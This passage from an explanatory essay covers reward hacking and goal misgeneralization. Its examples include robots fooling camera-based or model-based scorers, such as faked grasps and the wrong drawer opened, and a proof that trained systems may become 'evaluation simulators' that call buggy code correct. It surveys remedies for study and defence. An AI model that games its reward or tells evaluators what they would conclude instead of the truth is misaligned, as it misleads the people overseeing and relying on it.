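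score = (share of unfinished clips judged unfinished) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips judged finished)

The small weight heavily penalizes false reports of success. But an instruction that makes the model always answer "unfinished" scores 1, while one that gets 98% of the unfinished clips and all the finished ones right scores only 0.99. The researchers therefore ran the search several times and kept the best result. Robots trained with the new instructions did better in simulation and when putting a lid on a real pot. However, the unfinished clips all came from demonstrations that went on to succeed, so they wouldn't include a trick that only a robot in training would discover.

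*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared several models as the only source of reward on 40 tasks, with robots that began by moving at random. Robots trained on GPT-5's scores succeeded at least half the time on seven tasks, and those trained on Gemini's on five. Many of the others earned high scores without doing the task. Robots trained on scores from the researchers' own model, SOLE-R1, reached the same standard on 24 tasks. The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure to one main error.

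| Main error, as a share of failures | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER | SOLE-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting success despite contrary evidence | 42% | 38% | 35% | 9% |
| Giving credit for things that usually accompany success | 18% | 20% | 21% | 15% |
| Missing a brief contact or change | 14% | 17% | 19% | 34% |
| Being unable to tell an object's state | 11% | 13% | 15% | 29% |

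The general-purpose models sometimes judged that the robot had lifted an object when the view of it was blocked, or had grasped an object when the gripper was near it. The false grasp of 2017 misled a human judge in a similar way. SOLE-R1's training included many failed attempts. When Schroeder and colleagues trained a version without realistic failures, robots could exploit it much more easily.

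A rise in real success doesn't rule out exploitation of the reward model. For *CriticHack*, researchers trained a robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using scores from a reward model called Robometer. Success rose from 17% to 27%, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened a different drawer also rose, from 14% to 25%. On a real arm, these failures rose from 8% to 24%.

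The explanation is that most early attempts achieved little. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. If training limits how far the policy can move from its starting behaviour, then for each type of outcome c

new share of c ∝ old share of c × average of e^(r/β) over c

where r is the score and a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. As a rough illustration, suppose that every attempt gets the average score for its type, which for the remaining failures is about 0.18. With β = 0.5, the formula gives 30% successes and 23% wrong-drawer failures, close to what happened. Both types increase because both score well above average.

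These robots opened a real drawer rather than faking a picture. But Robometer's score depended more on whether a drawer seemed to open than on which drawer it was. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

### Causes, similarities and intentions

The third view makes it hard to choose a link in the causal chain. On a causal theory of reference, a word picks out something its users have been in contact with. The watcher is in contact with the strawberry only through light and her own eyes, and the system only through a camera, so contact alone doesn't favour the strawberry over its image. This is the qua problem again, applied to a series of causes instead of the several kinds one animal belongs to. Lewis has a better answer, because "anything that ends with a press of the button" covers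 strawberries, plastic copies and slipping fingers, which have little else in common, and so is a poor candidate by his standard. That gives a designer grounds for calling it the wrong goal, but the arm still pursued false detections.

The second view is more useful for predicting what agents will do. GPT-5 could give a high score to a gripper near an object because it looks enough like a grasp. Reinforcement learning also makes differences between how the scorer and people judge similarity matter more than they would in a random set of pictures. The scorer may agree with people about nearly every ordinary scene, but the agent earns reward by finding scenes that score highly, including those where people would disagree with the score.

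The evidence gives the most support to the fourth view as an account of which goal is correct. In the false-grasp case, people approved the clips, so the labels can't explain why the robot was wrong. It was wrong because the people wanted it to grasp the object and mistakenly thought it had. A defender of the first view can reply that people withdraw approval when they learn they were fooled. But a robot that relies on this practice has to distinguish informed judgements from mistaken ones, which requires some idea of what people were trying to judge.

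### Goals defined over a model of the world

Hibbard later worked on this problem himself, using the idea of a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent alter its own observations. An agent whose goal concerned only its observations could use the box to satisfy that goal. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people can avoid deceiving themselves in this way because they judge events by a mental model of the world. When they watch a film, they update their model of a make-believe world and not their model of the real one. He therefore proposes that an agent's utility function, which scores possible outcomes, should depend on the states of the world model the agent learns.

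Suppose the robot can fetch the red mug, which works 90% of the time, or hold up a photograph of it, which fools the camera 99% of the time.

| Action | Chance that the camera image shows a mug | Chance that the robot has brought the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the mug | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hold up the photograph | 0.99 | 0 |

Whether the robot has more reason to choose the photograph or to fetch the mug depends on whether its goal is about the mug's image or the mug itself. It can have a goal about the mug itself only if its model represents the mug separately from its image.

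Designers also have to connect the goal to the right part of the model. In an example from Hibbard (2011), *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent doesn't know its environment at first, so the designer can't name a part of the model in advance. Instead, the designer writes a specification, and the agent learns the model and then looks for something in it that matches. If the robot's model has a single variable for "mug-shaped thing in front of the camera", a specification of a mug could match that variable, and the designer would have the same pointing problem with the model as with the camera image.

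An agent with a goal of this kind has a reason to keep its observations accurate. Hibbard's example includes random changes in the environment, so an agent that replaced its observations would lose track of the state its goal is about.

### More cameras and other senses

Another remedy is to give the scorer more evidence. A side camera would have revealed the false grasp, and a scale under the mug would expose a photograph. If two cameras are each fooled by one position in 100, and their errors are independent, only one position in 10,000 fools both. But a robot that tries 100,000 positions will find about ten of these, and training will make it return to any that earn a reward.

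Errors in interpreting two pictures are rarely independent, especially if one model interprets both. Schroeder and colleagues' robots had a wrist camera and an outside camera, and the gripper sometimes blocked the wrist view. SOLE-R1, the model that scored the robots, often gave uncertain judgments about whether the robot had grasped an object when only one view showed this clearly. It usually gave a low score in these cases. This made it hard to exploit, but robots also got no reward for near misses they could have learned from.

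A capable enough system could defeat extra cameras altogether. Arbital's *Environmental goals* observes that it could put a screen in front of any of them.

### Rewards that the agent can't reach

A designer can also try to keep unwanted actions from affecting the reward. *CriticHack* did this in simulation. After each attempt, it copied the simulator's state, returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original position, and gave Robometer pictures of the altered scene. The wrong drawer had started partly open, so the pictures showed it partly open however far the robot had pulled it. When *CriticHack* rescored the starting policy's attempts this way, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.19, compared with 0.27 for all attempts. Training on these scores reduced wrong-drawer failures on the real arm to 11%, compared with 24% after training on the ordinary score. In a task where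 the robot had to stack one of two cubes, training on the ordinary score had raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%, while training with the altered pictures eliminated them.

The method depends on a simulator that records where everything is and a designer who knows which objects the robot should leave alone. It protects the reward only against changes to those objects, so a robot that found an angle from which the middle drawer looked open could still earn a high score.

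Arbital considers how to teach an agent not to interfere with its reward in general. In its example, the agent must put an apricot on a plate. At first, its actions are so limited that it can earn reward only by using a real apricot. Designers then gradually allow more actions, some of which make cheating easier, and give the agent a separate signal when it cheats. Finally, they switch this signal off, allow still more actions, and check whether the agent keeps producing apricots. It should also get better at producing them, because otherwise an agent that had stopped learning would also pass.

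Arbital describes this toy problem as untested. A sufficiently capable agent could learn to interfere with the extra signal too. Yudkowsky adds that the agent might learn only to avoid tampering itself. If someone else tampered with the reward button, an agent whose goal was apricots would probably keep producing them, but he is less hopeful about one that had only learned not to tamper.

Asking the watcher might be easier than relying on her button. Arbital suggests that a system could describe a case to people before creating it and ask whether it would count. Someone who would press the button for a perfect plastic strawberry on the pedestal could still say no if the system first told her it was plastic.

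## Whether more examples and questions remove the ambiguity

A system that can ask people about a plastic strawberry can ask about other doubtful cases too, and people can offer examples before it asks. If they choose the examples well, they may need only a few.

### Seven goals and four examples

Suppose the robot's owner thinks only three features could matter: being red, being a mug and standing to the left of the plate. A goal can require any one of these, any two or all three, which makes seven candidates. The first circled mug has all three features, so it fits every candidate, and so would three hundred more photographs of red mugs to the left of plates. The robot might become more confident in the narrowest goal, by the size principle, but it couldn't rule out any of the seven.

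The owner can do better with contrast examples that each differ from an earlier example in one feature. She circles what she would accept and crosses out what she wouldn't.

| Example | Owner's mark | Goals it rules out | Goals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug, left of the plate | circle | none | 7 |
| Blue mug, left of the plate | cross | any mug; anything on the left; any mug on the left | 4 |
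| Red mug, right of the plate | circle | red things on the left; red mugs on the left | 2 |
| A second plate, red, on the right | cross | any red thing | 1 |

Only "any red mug" is left. The method also works for longer lists of features. With n features there are 2ⁿ − 1 candidate goals, but one contrast example per feature is enough, because whether the owner accepts an object that lacks a feature shows whether that feature matters. For 20 features, 20 contrast examples would be enough to identify one goal among 1,048,575.

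This works partly because the list contains only goals that require certain features together. Three features define eight types of object, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort eight types into acceptable and unacceptable. Each of the four examples settles one type, so 2⁴ = 16 of these sortings still fit. One of them accepts red mugs and also blue plates on the right, and the robot ignores it only because someone decided in advance which kinds of goal to consider.

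### Features that nobody listed

The owner also left features off her list, such as "has been circled". Only the two things she wants have a circle on them, so this feature predicts all four of her marks. It would also predict the next hundred, because circling is how she tells the robot what she wants. A robot that had learned to fetch circled things might ignore an unmarked red mug and fetch a plate with a ring painted on it.

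If she tells the robot that an uncircled red mug in the cupboard would also do, she rules out "has been circled". But "has the owner's approval" still fits, much as the press of the watcher's button did.

Other features could still be part of the goal because they never varied. If both mugs she circled were empty, for example, the goal might be an empty red mug. If the two mugs share ten unlisted features, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 goals of the form "a red mug that also has these features" fit the examples, including the plain "red mug". She can test any of the ten features with another contrast example, but only if she thinks of that feature.

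### A pink mug in the demonstrations

Robots do learn from contrast examples. Devin, Abbeel and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Object-Centric Representations for Generalizable Robot Learning*, taught a robot to pour from a bottle into a brown mug. One network, trained on ordinary photographs, picked out possible objects in the camera image, and another described each object o by a list of numbers, f(o). The robot then learned weights, w, that determined how much attention each object received:

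attention to o = e^(w · f(o)) / (sum of the same quantity over all objects)

It learned the weights by predicting the arm's movements in demonstrations, so objects whose positions helped to predict the movements gained attention.

The brown mug was the only mug in the first demonstrations. When a pink mug was also present, the robot preferred it to the brown one and poured correctly in only 50% of trials. Devin and colleagues added six demonstrations of pouring into the brown mug while the pink one stood nearby. The pink mug's position didn't predict where the arm went, so the weights shifted toward features of the brown mug. The robot then chose correctly every time, even when the other mug was black and white.

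The contrast examples a learner needs depend on what it already treats as similar. A comparison policy learned directly from pixels, after part of it was first trained to detect the brown mug. It could pour into that mug and another brown one but ignored mugs of other colours. Six demonstrations with a pink mug would have taught this policy little, because it had never confused pink mugs with brown ones. If the owner wanted it to pour into any mug, the policy would have needed positive examples of other colours.

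Positive examples widen a goal, though not always as the teacher intends. A robot that had learned to sweep up an orange didn't always treat other citrus fruit the same way, so Devin and colleagues added demonstrations with limes and lemons. The robot then swept up all three and wasn't distracted by an apple, an apricot or a purple cup, but orange and green cups confused it. The researchers suggest that the cups' round bases looked like idealized fruit. The demonstrations had shown round things in citrus colours and hadn't included a cup among the things to ignore.

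Contrast examples can also help outside robotics. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020) paired original examples with edited versions and trained networks on the relation between the two. This worked better than just adding the edited examples to the training set. The networks generalized better to unfamiliar data on four tasks, including answering questions about pictures.

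### Asking about the robot's own attempts

A person can't foresee every case, but a robot can show her the cases it meets. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, a robot arm's reward was log p(success | image), computed by a classifier that was initially given 80 pictures of the finished task. At regular intervals, the robot showed a person the state the classifier had rated highest since the last question and asked whether it was a success.

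The researchers first tried asking about the states the classifier was least sure of, a common choice in this sort of learning, but this didn't work well. Training steers the robot toward states the classifier rates highly, so the most damaging mistakes are failures that the classifier rates as successes.

As another correction, they trained the classifier to tell the user's pictures of success from pictures of whatever the robot had reached so far. The table shows success rates over ten trials on a real robot arm.

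| Task | Questions and robot's own pictures | Questions only | Own pictures only | Plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book in a gap on a shelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The robot asked 25 questions about the mug, 50 about the cloth and 75 about the book, which is fewer than one per 200 time steps. The plain classifier always failed, so it needed some correction, but questions alone weren't always enough.

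The book task also shows an advantage of several success pictures over a single goal image. The shelf had more than one gap, and the pictures showed books in different gaps. The robot learned that any gap would do and usually chose the nearest.

These questions mainly stopped the robot from exploiting the classifier's mistakes, which does not by itself settle what the user meant. If the table never holds a second mug, the user will give the same answers whether she wants this particular mug on the coaster or any mug. To find out which she wants, the robot would need to ask about a picture that satisfies one goal but not the other.

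### Learning more than one goal

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a way to find such pictures. In their example, the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could sort them by animal or by background, and most training methods produce only one classifier. Their method has two stages:

1. Train one network with two or more outputs, called heads. Every head has to label the training photographs correctly, but the heads also have to give unrelated answers on a second, unlabelled set that includes some cows in deserts.
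2. Find the unlabelled photographs on which the heads disagree most, ask a person to label a few, and keep the head that gets the most right.

To make the answers unrelated, training reduces their mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer a reveals about the other's answer b:

I = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Suppose the unlabelled set has equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, each of the four pairs of answers has probability 1/4, and I is 0. If both classify by background, I is log 2. It is also log 2 if the heads always give opposite answers, since both then depend on the same feature, which is why Lee and colleagues didn't simply reward disagreement.

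One test of the method used pictures of birds. In the labelled set, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. Each classifier's score was its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. Two networks trained separately, without any pressure to differ, scored 34.8%, and the new method scored 82.4%. With four labels from the new setting, the new method also did better than two other methods did with 128.

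In another test, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a car or a truck, and a single label was enough to choose the right head. The researchers could also see that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so a person could choose between them without labelling anything. Lee and colleagues suggest automating this choice by comparing the region each head relies on with a box or mask that someone has already drawn.

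A marked image could therefore help a robot choose among goals it has already learned. A mask on the mug would favour a head that depends on the mug itself over one that depends on the mug's position relative to the plate. The mask couldn't distinguish "red" from "mug", because both features occupy the same pixels.

Concept extrapolation, an approach associated with the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, applies a similar idea to agents. In the game where the coin had always been at the right-hand end, the agent explores new levels without reward and works out two reward functions that fit its training. It can pursue both, or show a person two pictures, one scored highly by each function, and ask which is better. One answer is enough to decide between the coin and the end of the level. The HappyFaces test pictures pose the same problem for classifiers, since an irrelevant feature accompanies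 the facial expression in every labelled picture.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that the success of such methods depends heavily on how often the intended feature and the accidental one agree in the unlabelled pictures. The method of Lee and colleagues worked best when the two agreed half the time. A rival method, which pushes its classifiers to disagree on every unlabelled picture, worked best when the features never agreed. Away from these values, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points. If the features always agree in the unlabelled pictures too, neither method can separate them.

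The choice of network also mattered, since using the second-best design or form of pretraining instead of the best reduced accuracy by up to 20 points. So even when a learner is asked for different hypotheses, its inductive bias still influences which ones it finds.

One possible remedy is to learn more hypotheses. Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads on a simple problem with points on a plane, which together covered the range of straight boundaries that fit the data. On realistic pictures, however, Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from using more than two. They also point out that a person's answers can't select the intended hypothesis if it isn't among those learned. If the robot has learned only "red things" and "things on the left", and the owner meant something else, the owner can only choose the better of the two.

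### Choosing situations that separate the goals

When engineers can generate new training situations, they can look for ones in which candidate goals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains why a few such situations may not be enough in ordinary training. Suppose the robot trains on 1,000 tables, and the red mug is away from its usual spot on five of them. A robot that always goes to the usual spot succeeds on the other 995. If training stops once the success rate is within 1% of the best possible, it may produce this robot. More generally, suppose the goals lead to different behaviour in a share α of training situations, scores run from 0 to 1, and training guarantees only a score within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, training can produce a policy that always pursues the wrong goal.

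The proposed alternative depends on regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible score in a situation θ:

regret(π, θ) = best possible score in θ − score of π in θ

The policy is then trained to minimize its largest regret. The robot that always goes to the spot has almost no average regret, but its regret is 1 on any table where the mug has moved. A second algorithm finds such tables for the robot to train on.

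In theory, this guarantees a limit on regret. A policy that can see each situation could in principle act perfectly in all of them, so the smallest possible maximum regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every situation, and therefore on average over any mix of situations it meets later.

The researchers tested the idea in mazes where a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The coin game had needed only 2%, and in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. In the corner maze, every regret-based method they tried succeeded at 1%. The most advanced one could also edit mazes and received exact regret values from a program that solved them. It did well in every game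 even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

Outside a small maze, nobody can supply exact regret values. The practical version estimated the best possible score by the highest score the agent had ever achieved in the same maze. This failed in a game where the mouse used keys to open chests. The training mazes usually had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key made sense. The test mazes had ten keys and only three chests, so a mouse that kept collecting keys wasted its time. The agent rarely did well in such mazes by chance, so the estimates of its regret were too low, and the method that could edit mazes did worse than ordinary training. Similarly, if the household robot has never fetched the red mug from the right of the plate, nobody can tell from its records that it could have scored higher by doing so.

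The researchers acknowledge that the method also assumes the reward is correct in the situations that separate the goals. In the mazes, a program rewarded the mouse for reaching the cheese, wherever the cheese was. A robot that learns its reward from marked images has no such program. If every marked image shows the red mug on the left, the robot's reward is ambiguous on exactly the tables the second algorithm would choose. The algorithm might find those tables, but someone would still have to say which outcome was right.

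### Asking what may vary

A robot can ask directly which features matter instead of asking whether particular outcomes are acceptable. *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (Costinescu and Burschka, 2025) describes a system that does this after watching one demonstration. It compares the scene before and after, then asks which changed objects matter, which of their changed properties matter, and what range of values is acceptable.

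In one example, a person pours milk into a bowl. The carton now contains less milk, but only because the person needed to fill the bowl, so the person says that only the bowl matters. The bowl may also have moved slightly when someone touched it, and the person can say that its position is irrelevant. The bowl now holds 0.3 litres, and the person accepts anything from 0.28 to 0.32 litres in any container for liquids. After ten questions, the robot had a description of S*, the set of acceptable states, and could try to reach one of those states in a different kitchen.

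Costinescu and Burschka took some inspiration from version spaces, an older AI method that keeps track of all the hypotheses still consistent with the examples. The owner's table of seven goals is a small version space. It shares a weakness with their system, which is that the robot can ask only about properties its designers have entered in its database. If the database has no entry for "was a present", the robot will never ask about it.

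Starting with questions about what changed keeps their number down, but it can miss things that were supposed to stay the same. For example, a person who pours milk without disturbing the tablecloth may care a good deal about the tablecloth. Asking about everything would be tedious, because the number of questions can grow as the number of objects times the number of properties times the number of values needed to describe a range. With 20 objects, ten properties each and two values per range, that could mean 400 questions.

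### Would a capable system ask anyway?

Some people who work on alignment expect this problem to shrink as systems become more capable. Doing science requires noticing when two hypotheses fit the same data and finding an experiment to separate them. The first time a coin appeared in the middle of a level, a system that could do this would notice that "get the coin" and "go right" both fit its training. It could then try each one or ask a person. They argue that a system that couldn't notice the ambiguity would also be too limited to do much harm.

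Noticing the ambiguity doesn't make a system care which goal people intended. A calculation can show the difference that caring makes. Suppose that fetching the right thing is worth 1 to a robot, fetching the wrong thing is worth 0, and asking the owner first subtracts 0.1. If the robot's goal is to fetch whatever the owner intended, and it gives equal probability to the red mug and to whatever stands in the old spot, then acting at once is worth 0.5 on average and asking is worth 0.9, so it should ask.

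Now suppose the robot's goal is to fetch whatever stands in the old spot. Acting at once is worth 1, and asking is worth 0.9 whatever the owner replies, because the reply won't change what the robot does. Better reasoning would only make the robot more certain that it shouldn't ask.

The optimistic argument therefore applies to systems that treat their own goal as uncertain. An assistance game builds in this uncertainty, and the two-headed classifiers do something similar on a small scale. Even these systems ask only if they are uncertain enough. With the same penalty for asking, a robot that puts 97% of its probability on the old spot does better by acting at once, since 0.97 is more than 0.9. If its inductive bias made it overconfident, it would skip the question that could have corrected it.

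Engineers could also train a system to ask questions. But if they reward questions during training, the system might learn to ask only when asking earns a reward, and engineers couldn't see the difference until the rewards stopped. This possibility doesn't show that a capable system will end up with the wrong goal. A system trained on many varied requests might learn to do what people intend because that goal fits most of the examples. But the goal of doing whatever earns people's approval would usually fit them equally well.

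### When two goals agree throughout training

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general result about such cases. Let U be the score that training uses, such as 1 for bringing the red mug and 0 otherwise, and let Ũ be another goal, such as bringing whatever stands left of the plate. Training is ambiguous between them if the same policies are optimal for both in every set of conditions σ that training includes:

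argmax over π of E_σ[U] = argmax over π of E_σ[Ũ]

Suppose also that, in some conditions outside training, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U. For the robot, a table with the mug on the right would be enough. The proof then has four steps:

1. Consider an agent that acts optimally for Ũ in all conditions, including those outside training.
2. In the training conditions, whatever is optimal for Ũ is also optimal for U, so this agent gets the best possible score throughout training.
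3. If training may produce any agent that gets the best possible score, it may produce this one.
4. In the new conditions, the agent competently pursues Ũ and does very badly by U.

The title of the work refers to the special case in which developers want an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things they can't check. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that judges whether computer code is correct. An engineer marks its answers and never makes a mistake during training. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" are then both optimal. They lead to different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find, because a system with the second goal would call the faulty code correct. Friedl and colleagues call such a system an evaluation simulator.

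This is a more general form of the problem with "has been circled". It gets worse if the person marking the answers makes mistakes the system can learn to predict. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, every system that gets the best possible score must then be an evaluation simulator, because honest answers would lose points.

The third step contains the main assumption, that the training method is indifferent. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent if, as far as the developers know, it may produce any of the agents that get the best possible score. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption. But real training methods have inductive biases, and the theorem gives no probability for either goal. It shows that perfect scores can't guarantee the intended goal, which is a weaker claim than the word "impossibility" may suggest.

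The result also requires the two goals to agree exactly throughout training. A single table with the mug on the right is enough to distinguish the mug from the spot as the goal, if training continues until the robot's score is perfect. In practice, training stops somewhat earlier, and the result about minimax regret shows that a wrong goal can then remain despite a few examples that separate the two.

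Friedl and colleagues also make the developers' task easier by assuming that the system and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. A robot with a single concept for mugs, teacups and beakers wouldn't fit these assumptions, so the real problem may be harder than the one they analyse.

Developers can still use a training method that favours some goals over others that fit the examples equally well. They could choose a network whose inductive bias favours the intended goal, although they would need experimental evidence of that bias. They could also give feedback on the system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this second approach and tests on systems that developers have deliberately given hidden knowledge. For the robot, engineers might penalize any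 network in which the plate's position influences where the arm goes. They could do this even if every training table had the mug on the left, but they would first have to suspect that the plate's position might matter.
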